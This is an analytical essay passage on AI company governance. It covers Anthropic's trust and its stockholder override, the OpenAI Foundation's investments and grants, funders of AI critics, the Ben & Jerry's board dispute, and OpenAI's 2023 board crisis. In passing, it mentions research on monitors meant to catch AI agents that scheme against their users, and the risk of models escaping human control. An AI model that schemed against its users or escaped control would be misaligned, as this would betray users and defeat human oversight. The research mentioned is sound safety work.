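Other scholars see the override as a strength. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a conflict built into both OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money from investors who want profit and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of it to sacrifice. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they argue that Anthropic is much less likely to suffer a breakdown like the one at Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought its corporate owner. Fortune (2026) reports that they see the key difference as the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's investors to terminate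 the arrangement.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 supports having a formal override with a high threshold. Its investors had no legal way to remove the board that dismissed Altman, so they and the staff used threats. A formal override gives angry investors an alternative to threats, and a high threshold means the trustees lose only when nearly everyone with a vote opposes them.

However, this kind of stability mainly protects investors. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove their powers may avoid the decisions most likely to provoke those stockholders, which could include the delays that matter most for safety.

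Fried and Reiter were also writing in May 2026, before Anthropic proposed Founder LLC. If TheZvi has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees are now the people best able to overrule the trust. That makes the trust a weaker check, because the founders run the company whose balance it is supposed to judge. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less reason than most owners to chase profit, but the remaining 20% of each founder's shares is still worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

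For now the trust adds little protection against outside investors, because the founders can already outvote them. It is also weak against the founders if they and the employees agree. It could matter most if the founders fall out, or after they leave. TheZvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

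### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues say that the trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. If the trust were a charity, an attorney general could also sue trustees who neglected its purpose.

Stein-Perlman first feared that this arrangement would let stockholders subvert the trust. Someone he consulted said it was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the rules is to balance the mission with stockholders' interests. An investor could sue trustees for choosing directors who ignored profit, a complaint that would fail against the directors of a charity bound only to its mission.

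A stockholder who cared about safety could instead complain that the trustees had given it too little weight, and some employees who own shares might want to. They would first have to gather enough shares to sue, and then show that the trustees had failed to strike a proper balance, even though the published purpose leaves that balance almost entirely to the trustees' judgment. The company could also sue, but it acts through its board, so directors would have to accuse the trustees of choosing the wrong directors.

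## What the mission requires when a foundation invests and makes grants

The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its assets in OpenAI, while the trustees of Anthropic's trust have no assets to invest and make no grants. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes figures from the Foundation's latest tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, which made it the largest US charity by assets.

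The Foundation therefore gets richer whenever OpenAI grows, even if the growth comes from releasing models too early.

### The duty to diversify

Nearly every American state, including Delaware and California, has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which governs how charities invest. Besides exercising the usual care, managers must judge each holding as part of the whole portfolio and normally spread the money across different investments. If a company's shares fall by 60%, a foundation that owns nothing else loses 60% of its wealth, while one with twenty equal holdings loses 3%. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI boom collapses, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

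The Act allows exceptions. A donor can direct a charity to keep particular shares. Managers can also keep a concentrated holding if they reasonably decide that special circumstances make this better for the charity's purposes. They may consider whether an asset has special value for those purposes. The investment rules do not cover property that a charity holds mainly to carry out its work, such as a museum's paintings.

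No donor gave the Foundation its stake in OpenAI, so its directors have to argue that the shares themselves help the mission. They could cite control of the company, but that may not be a good reason to keep the whole $140 billion stake. The Foundation appoints the company's board through its special Class N shares, so if that power does not depend on its other stock, it could keep those shares, sell much of the rest, and still choose the board.

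A better argument for keeping the ordinary stock is that the mission concerns who benefits from AGI. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, the Foundation's stake will be the public's share of that wealth, and selling now would pass the later gains to private investors. However, those investors would pay for the growth they expect and would take the loss if it never came.

### Tobacco shares and the Paris Agreement

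The English case *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992) dealt with investments that may work against a charity's purpose. The Bishop of Oxford, Richard Harries, argued that the Commissioners, who managed much of the Church of England's wealth, gave too much weight to financial returns. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, reasoned that most charities need money and can do more with more of it, so trustees should normally seek the highest return consistent with commercial prudence. His reasoning is close to that in *Cowan v Scargill*, the miners' pension case, except that an investment can directly damage a charity's purpose.

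Nicholls accepted that an investment sometimes conflicts with a charity's purpose. His examples, according to Civil Society's *Lord Richard Harries, 1936-2026*, included tobacco shares for a cancer research charity and brewery shares for a temperance charity. He still refused the bishop's request. According to *Trustees Investing using Wider Considerations*, he thought trustees could accept a worse return for ethical reasons only very rarely, and warned them against "making moral statements at the expense of the charity".

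Thirty years later, the trustees of the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust asked the High Court to approve a stricter investment policy. WTLR's *Butler-Sloss & ors v Charity Commission & anr* (2022) explains that both charities existed mainly to protect the environment and relieve poverty. Their trustees wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris Agreement on climate change, although this might reduce returns. The court approved the policy. Somers-Joce and Koch (2022), in *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission*, emphasise the court's holding that trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes.

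The judge, Michael Green, did not automatically bar investments that conflict with those purposes. Trustees have to weigh "the extent of the potential conflict against the risk of financial detriment" (quoted in the UK government's *Government response*). If they do this properly and adopt a reasonable policy, they have done their duty, even if a judge would have chosen differently. A commentary, *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, finds that the decision gives trustees more discretion than lawyers previously thought they had.

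Neither case binds an American court. But the American Act also lets managers consider the charity's purposes when they invest, so a judge in Delaware or California might find the reasoning useful.

### AI shares in a safety foundation's portfolio

An AI company conflicts with a safety mission less obviously than a tobacco company conflicts with cancer research. Cigarettes cause cancer whoever makes them, but a careful developer might make AI safer than it would otherwise be, so trustees could reasonably disagree about whether to hold a particular company's shares. Few AI shares would be as clear a case as Nicholls's examples, and trustees would usually have to do the weighing Green described.

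Suppose a grant-maker has $1 billion and holds a tenth of it in shares in several AI developers. It expects those shares to earn two percentage points more a year than the alternatives, so selling them would cost it $2 million a year. It has no influence over the developers, and if it bought the shares from other investors, the developers received none of its money. Both the conflict and the cost of avoiding it are small, so the trustees could keep the shares or sell them.

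A foundation's managers might have a safety reason to keep shares in AI companies. If AI advances faster than people expect, those shares will probably rise, and the foundation will have more to spend when safety work is most urgent. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging.

This argument is much weaker for an owner that controls the company. A hedge compensates an investor for a bad event they can't prevent, like insurance against a flood. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can prevent some of the danger, and their hedge would reward the Foundation for letting it grow. If the Foundation sold half its stock, it would lose only half as much from a costly delay, and its directors would find the delay easier to approve.

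The financial case for keeping all the stock is also weaker than it looks, because the Foundation plans to spend only a small part of what it has, while Nicholls was thinking of charities that could do more with more money. Suppose selling the whole $140 billion reduced the Foundation's returns by two percentage points, or $2.8 billion a year. Even if the proceeds then earned only 1%, they would bring in $1.4 billion a year, more than the $1 billion the Foundation has promised to spend in its first full year of large-scale giving.

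A court would probably let the directors keep the shares if they had weighed all this and written down their reasons, but they should probably still sell a good part of the ordinary stock over several years. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the endowment as a single stake that is hard to turn into cash. The listing that OpenAI plans for 2027 should make gradual sales much easier.

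### Grants and the 5% rule

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience but set no timetable (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

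| Measure | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Minimum promised in March 2026 for the next year | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| 5% payout for the last 65 days of 2025 | $1.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 5% payout for a full year | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Pledge with no timetable | $25 billion | 15% |

American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as one, although some commentators suggested after the restructuring that it had become a private foundation.

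A full year's 5% is also the wrong standard for 2025, because the Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and has held its present stake only since 28 October. Five per cent for the remaining 65 days comes to roughly $1.5 billion, and a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay it. By that measure, the $1 billion in approved grants is a little low but not scandalous. The gap becomes much wider for 2026, when 5% would be at least $8.35 billion unless the stake lost value.

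Critics who want the payout rule should be careful about asking the tax authority to reclassify the Foundation as a private foundation. A private foundation and its insiders may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so the Foundation might have to give up some of its power over OpenAI. Private foundations can also exclude assets used directly for charitable work from the payout calculation, and the directors could argue that the controlling shares qualify. A public promise to pay out 5% a year would avoid both problems.

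The OpenAI Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. In August 2026 it was advertising more than 20 jobs, including one for setting up its grantmaking systems, and it described its team as "still small". AI safety research is also a small field. The Alignment Project, a British fund for independent research on making AI do what people intend, has about $34 million and is one of the largest of its kind. A single $8.35 billion payout would fund it about 245 times over.

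Spending slowly has drawbacks too. The Foundation would take 25 years to honour its $25 billion pledge at $1 billion a year, but only three if it spent 5% of its present assets each year. A director who shared Paul Christiano's view of the danger over the next three years would want most of the safety money spent in that time.

### Health research, jazz archives and the written purpose

Taylor divides the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity into two tasks: helping people use AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the dangers. The programmes the foundation has announced cover both.

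| Programme | Amount announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Understanding, detecting and treating the disease |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Scientific datasets open to researchers |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million to begin | Responses to AI's effects on work |
| AI Resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final in June 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
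| People-First AI Fund | $100 million in two rounds | Local charities, arts groups and newsrooms |

Health research fits the purpose fairly well. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that AI can already produce new mathematics without new data, but that many medical discoveries will need more observations of the world. Some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One grant will therefore fund open data on how drugs move through the body, which is a common reason they fail in clinical trials. Another will test whether a charity can buy and publish the records of abandoned drugs so that researchers can learn from them. If AI systems turn this data into treatments, people who never use a chatbot will benefit.

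The community grants are harder to connect to AGI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients, including the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may choose any AI product or none. This sensibly guards against using charitable money to find customers for OpenAI, but it also means the Foundation may pay the ordinary running costs of a charity that doesn't use AI. The Foundation answers that people already trust local organisations, and that these should help shape how their communities use the technology.

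A court would very probably accept all of these programmes, since the directors need only reasonably believe that the programmes serve the purpose. In the California hospital case, the charity wanted to replace its main activity with clinics, whereas the Foundation has added health and community work while keeping its power over the company.

Directors who serve only the mission still have to decide which uses of the money serve it best. The US National Institutes of Health alone spends more than $40 billion a year, and $125 million for health data is about 0.3% of that. The same sum is more than three times the size of the Alignment Project. This comparison favours safety research, but a dataset on drugs is much more likely to produce something useful than an attempt to control machines that nobody has built yet.

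The Foundation kept control of OpenAI, but it now spends much of its money on the kinds of work included in the plan that Not For Private Gain opposed.

### How much has gone to catastrophic risk

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the AI resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalls that OpenAI's early team thought the outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He now considers alignment only one part of the work, and compares AI to electricity, which became safe through circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and building codes. He still wants more alignment research, as well as independent institutions to evaluate models.

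Three of the programme's four areas concern possible catastrophes: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, and models that escape human control. The fourth, AI's effect on young people, is important for other reasons. Even if the whole $130 million counted as work on catastrophic risk, it would be about 0.08% of the Foundation's assets. The real figure could be lower because some of the money is for young people, or higher because of grants approved since June. Outsiders cannot calculate it because none of the ten latest announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's website names the programme's recipients.

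In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), this included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on aligning AI that is more capable than people. About a quarter of the total went to safety. In 2025, the year the Foundation became rich, $40.5 million of roughly $41 million went to community organisations, which left almost nothing for catastrophic risk.

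Most of the criticism has been about the size of these sums. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant-maker, called the $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount of money". But Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity says the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

Grants are only part of how the Foundation can serve its mission. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that it is equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity, which is hard to measure with a tax form. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* also distinguishes the Foundation's giving from its role as a moral compass for the company. One decision to stop a dangerous test might do more good than a year of grants. Generous giving should not persuade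 anyone that the directors are using their power over the company well.

### Who can pay for criticism of an AI company

Independent evaluators sometimes have to publish findings that embarrass AI companies, so they need funders who will let them. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, first administered the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which provided a buffer between the companies and the researchers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that share over $5 million.

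Several of these projects could produce results the donors would not welcome. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is testing agents' hacking skills. But all 11 projects study the technology, and none examines whether a company kept its safety promises or whether its board is independent. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" research, so this is unlikely to change.

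OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the UK AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects and that OpenAI said its money would not influence the process. The arrangement replaces a company's judgment with that of a government, which has its own interests, but it keeps the donor from choosing which critics to fund.

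OpenAI chose the recipients itself in a smaller programme, worth up to $2 million, for research on AI and mental health. It reports in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) that its own experts reviewed more than 1,000 applications. Critics quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy called this sort of funding "grantwashing", because it can give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unaddressed.

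The OpenAI Foundation's record with critics is mixed. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organising network that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that the network would stay in the coalition. But during the Musk litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed the private communications of several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation. One such grant is good evidence that the Foundation will tolerate a critic, but weaker evidence that people who want its money will feel free to criticise OpenAI.

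Most of the charitable wealth from Anthropic has been promised but not yet given. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, a stake worth roughly $110 billion at the offer price. A general promise to give to charity has no named recipient who could sue for the money, and the founders decide what to support until they give the shares away. They also need a minimum shareholding to take part in Founder LLC, which may be a reason to give slowly.

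Anthropic has separately pledged company stock to a public benefit fund. The duties of the fund's managers depend on its legal form, as with other company-funded bodies. A charity that owned the stock outright would have to decide whether to diversify. If the fund were instead a programme within Anthropic, the company's directors could weigh its cost against stockholders' interests, like any other expense.

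| Funder | Who chooses the grants | Is the purpose legally binding? | Can it fund critics of its donor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board, mostly company directors, and its staff | Yes, but the purpose is very broad | Yes, and it has done so at least once |
| AI Safety Fund | The Frontier Model Forum | Depends on the fund's legal form | Technical criticism, yes; criticism of company conduct is unlikely |
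| Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute | Government policy and grant terms set it | Yes, because OpenAI has no say in selection |
| OpenAI's mental health grants | OpenAI's own experts | No separate charitable purpose | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders, until they give the money to others | Not before they make a gift | Only if the founders wish, until then |
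| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff, mainly with one couple's money | To charity in general; not to AI safety alone | Critics of AI companies, yes; critics of the couple, less easily |

Independent grant-makers have the most freedom to fund research on how AI companies behave, but they are less bound to AI safety than the OpenAI Foundation is to its mission. Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds global health and could move money there from AI. The only promises this could break are those it made to its grantees.

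Even independent funders often have some connection with the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested. A researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic may therefore struggle to find a large funder whose main donor has never held a stake in the company.

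## Whether mission-bound controllers have protected their missions

Scholars disagree about how a mission controller is likely to fail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned Harvard Law Review note, predicts that controllers will give way to people who want profit. Fried and Reiter accept that controllers may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company where they think it first happened.

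### Too little or too much

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. A buyer might offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder owns too little to feel responsible for the result, so most would sell. Directors who want to avoid a takeover may start polluting first.

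The usual way to protect a company's mission is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift* argues that this protected them from the wrong people. AI companies pay scarce engineers in shares, and their suppliers of computing power are often investors too. The note calls these engineers and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, but they can also stop the company from working. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

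Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward managers for raising profits, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay people for producing it. If investors also can't replace the controllers, nobody corrects their mistakes. They looked for companies that combine outside investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and found only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

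### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and, to secure the deal, agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever on some questions.

Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and the other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge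 of all the staff, so the board had no employees of its own to carry out its decisions.

For two decades this worked without an open fight. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. The company also brought out flavours supporting various causes. Private tensions were frequent, and the directors at times considered suing.

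### Ice cream in the occupied territories

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, both in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger could not stop supplying the settlements, because Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location.

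On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the sentence did not reflect its position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones.

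The directors could reasonably claim they acted within their powers. Fried and Reiter disagree, because the company's articles call its mission "nonpartisan" and its historical priorities were mainly farming, ingredients and philanthropy. But the articles, which they quote in a footnote, also commit the company to eliminating injustices in its "international communities", and the board's veto expressly covered licences. The directors sued Unilever over the transfer in July 2022 and settled that December, so no court decided who was right.

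Even with a perfect legal case, the directors would have struggled to get their way. Unilever controlled the staff, the website and the assets that Zinger needed, and it could give them to him before a court decided whether it was allowed to.

### How the owner replaced the board

In the settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. But Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked its public statements.

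In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum then limited the independent directors to nine years, including time already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the owner's two appointees remained on the board.

The directors challenged these changes in the existing lawsuit. In March 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation won permission to join the case because Magnum had stopped funding it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum said it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were in line with the merger agreement. In August a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever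 of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ten days later, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that three new independent directors had joined, with experience in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice.

Cohen and Greenfield want to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees a stake. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's "is not for sale", according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

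People close to the company disagree about whether its mission has survived. In September 2026 Cohen complained that the company had avoided criticising the Trump administration. A spokesperson cited recent campaigns on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, and a new flavour promoted with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" (Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026)). Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on political issues, but its owner has shown that it can remove guardians who take that campaigning too far.

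### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had much more legal power, because their nonprofit fully controlled the business and they appear to have had a duty only to its mission. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, had only a few minutes' notice.

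Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was probably legally correct, since the directors owed loyalty to the mission rather than the business.

On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

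The staff had a strong financial reason to sign. Investors were backing out of plans to buy employees' shares. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital went through in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million. But many employees may also have trusted Altman or found the board's explanation inadequate, and their signatures alone don't show why they signed.

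The board gave in on 22 November, and Altman came back as chief executive. He rejoined the board the following March. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors could lawfully dismiss Altman and refuse to take him back, but legal control of a company is worth much less when its main asset is people who can leave. If the directors had refused, they might have kept control of a company with about 70 employees while the other 700 built similar systems at Microsoft without nonprofit oversight.

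*Amoral Drift* suggests paying staff in ways that weaken this incentive. For example, employees could receive more shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had caused accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that was already drifting could set easy targets. Three years may also be too short, because a researcher's work could cause harm long after the shares are paid out.

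Another idea is to pay employees in cash raised from special bonds. With one kind, the company would not have to repay the lenders if it met its social goals, so abandoning the mission would cost the shareholders money. But few investors would lend on those terms, and they would probably lend far less than an AI company needs to pay its engineers.

### Why the directors acted

The directors' motives matter because Fried and Reiter treat Altman's dismissal as an attempt to protect safety. Press reports described worries that he was commercialising too fast, and a dispute over a paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. One former director later said the aim was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

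But the board's public complaint was about honesty. The directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors also testified in the Musk trial that Altman had misled them. Directors who cared only about profit might also dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty. If that was the main reason, the episode is less an example of mission-bound directors overreaching than of a board acting before it had secured the support of staff and investors.

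Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other reasons, including personal dislike. They argue that the result was the same whatever the motive, and doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis. Such directors would surely have consulted Microsoft first, which might have been enough to prevent the dismissal, but they would not have learned from this whether Altman was the right person to run the company.

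### What two breakdowns can prove

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors cannot remove are dangerous to investors and possibly to their own missions. They show convincingly that such guardians can cause harm, but the evidence that they are likely to is much weaker.

Only two companies have had such guardians, and Fried and Reiter warn against assuming that they will always fail. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before the public break, and OpenAI's for-profit arm had existed for more than four years before its own. That makes two breakdowns in roughly 26 years of operation, and one more company with a decade of quiet success would noticeably lower that rate. Successes are also harder to see than breakdowns, since a director who talks a chief executive out of a bad idea rarely makes the news.

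The harm to investors is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement about Israel. Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the announcement from that of the business news, as Klick and Sitkoff tried to do for Hershey. The American pension funds together sold holdings worth almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion.

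OpenAI's investors faced a real risk of loss but did not suffer one. Three months after the crisis, the company was worth nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Fried and Reiter write that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, but only "endangered" clearly applies to OpenAI.

The claim that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted is strongest for Ben & Jerry's, because Zinger can now sell the ice cream indefinitely. But Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the directors won promises of money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may also have cared more about taking a public stand than about the sales.

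For OpenAI, the claim depends on what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman. Fried and Reiter point out that Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found rival companies. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier without a boardroom crisis, so Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Researchers who leave OpenAI can also still work on safety elsewhere. Gioino quotes Fried as saying that overall safety "seems" to have suffered, which is a fair guess that nobody can test.

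The directors' decision to remove Altman may have been sensible even though it failed. If they thought he was hiding serious risks from them, a moderate chance of removing him could have been worth taking.

Fried discloses that he has acted as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That is a reason to check his account of Ben & Jerry's against the documents, including what he says about the company's articles, though it does not make his argument wrong.

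The two predictions are also partly compatible. In both companies the guardians took a drastic step, which fits Fried and Reiter's account, and then lost to people with more money or practical power, which fits *Amoral Drift*. That defeat gives their successors reason to be cautious. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon, since the directors know that key engineers could leave and that the Foundation gains when the company does well. They expect the risk to grow over decades, as new directors arrive whom nobody can predict today. For the next few years, then, even the main critics of overactive guardians think guardians are more likely to do too little than too much.

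### Why Novo Nordisk is a weak comparison

Supporters of foundation control often point to Denmark, where foundations have long controlled large companies. The best known of these companies is Novo Nordisk, which makes drugs for diabetes and obesity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the company's directors, yet public investors buy the company's shares without much fear that the foundation will act against their interests.

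The foundation has four objectives:

- to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related companies
- to support medical research, including research on hormones and metabolism
- to support research hospital activities within diabetes in Denmark
- to support scientific, humanitarian and social purposes

Fried and Reiter think the foundation achieves the first of its four aims simply by keeping control of Novo Nordisk, which discourages takeovers. The other three need money, which comes from the company, so the foundation can do more of its charitable work when Novo Nordisk sells more medicine. It rarely has to choose between its mission and the company's profits.

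Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* attributes the difference to why a nonprofit wants control. Some nonprofits own a company for its income, which they spend on charity. Others own one to direct how it behaves, for example to make it hire disadvantaged workers or develop a technology responsibly. The nonprofits that control Novo Nordisk and Hershey belong to the first group, and Hershey's profits support a school. Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit belonged to the second.

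A foundation that seeks income from a company fails if the profits never reach the people it is meant to help. A foundation that seeks to direct a company's conduct can fail even while the company thrives, because outside investors may push the managers away from the mission. The clothing company Patagonia combines both aims, with one body receiving its profits for environmental causes and a purpose trust overseeing how it makes its clothes. But Patagonia has no outside investors, so it avoids the conflict that makes OpenAI and Anthropic difficult cases.

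OpenAI's restructuring has made the company harder to classify. Eldar and Ørberg think the change appears to move it towards the income model, because the Foundation now holds a large stake and plans to spend the proceeds on health and AI resilience. Fried and Reiter think the conflict with investors is as severe as before, because the Foundation must still put safety ahead of profit. Each description fits part of the arrangement, because the directors have a legal duty to put safety first even though the Foundation benefits financially from OpenAI's profits. If the directors come to see grant-making as their main job, they will have the same reason to want high sales as Novo Nordisk's foundation has.

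### What the Danish studies measure

Eldar and Ørberg cite research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021), who found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark often perform strongly. Standard theory predicts the opposite. A foundation's directors do not personally keep the profits, so they should have less reason to supervise managers closely, and the company should find it harder to raise capital.

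*Amoral Drift* summarises evidence from research on successful foundations that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep commercial motives from taking over, and that companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI has little separation, since most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but they serve one-year terms, which may make it harder for them to think of themselves as owners.

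These studies measure commercial performance, so they don't show that a foundation can make an AI company safer. Suppose one company earns a 12% return by releasing its products quickly, and another earns 8% because its foundation keeps requiring more tests. A study of returns would rank the first company higher, even if the second had prevented a disaster. If a foundation exists to make a company give up some profit, strong financial results could even mean that the foundation is failing.

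The companies are also hard to compare. According to Eldar and Ørberg, European foundations tend to control businesses with reliable income, such as well-known consumer brands and drug makers with patents. These businesses might do well under any owner. AI companies spend enormous sums on a technology that changes every few months.

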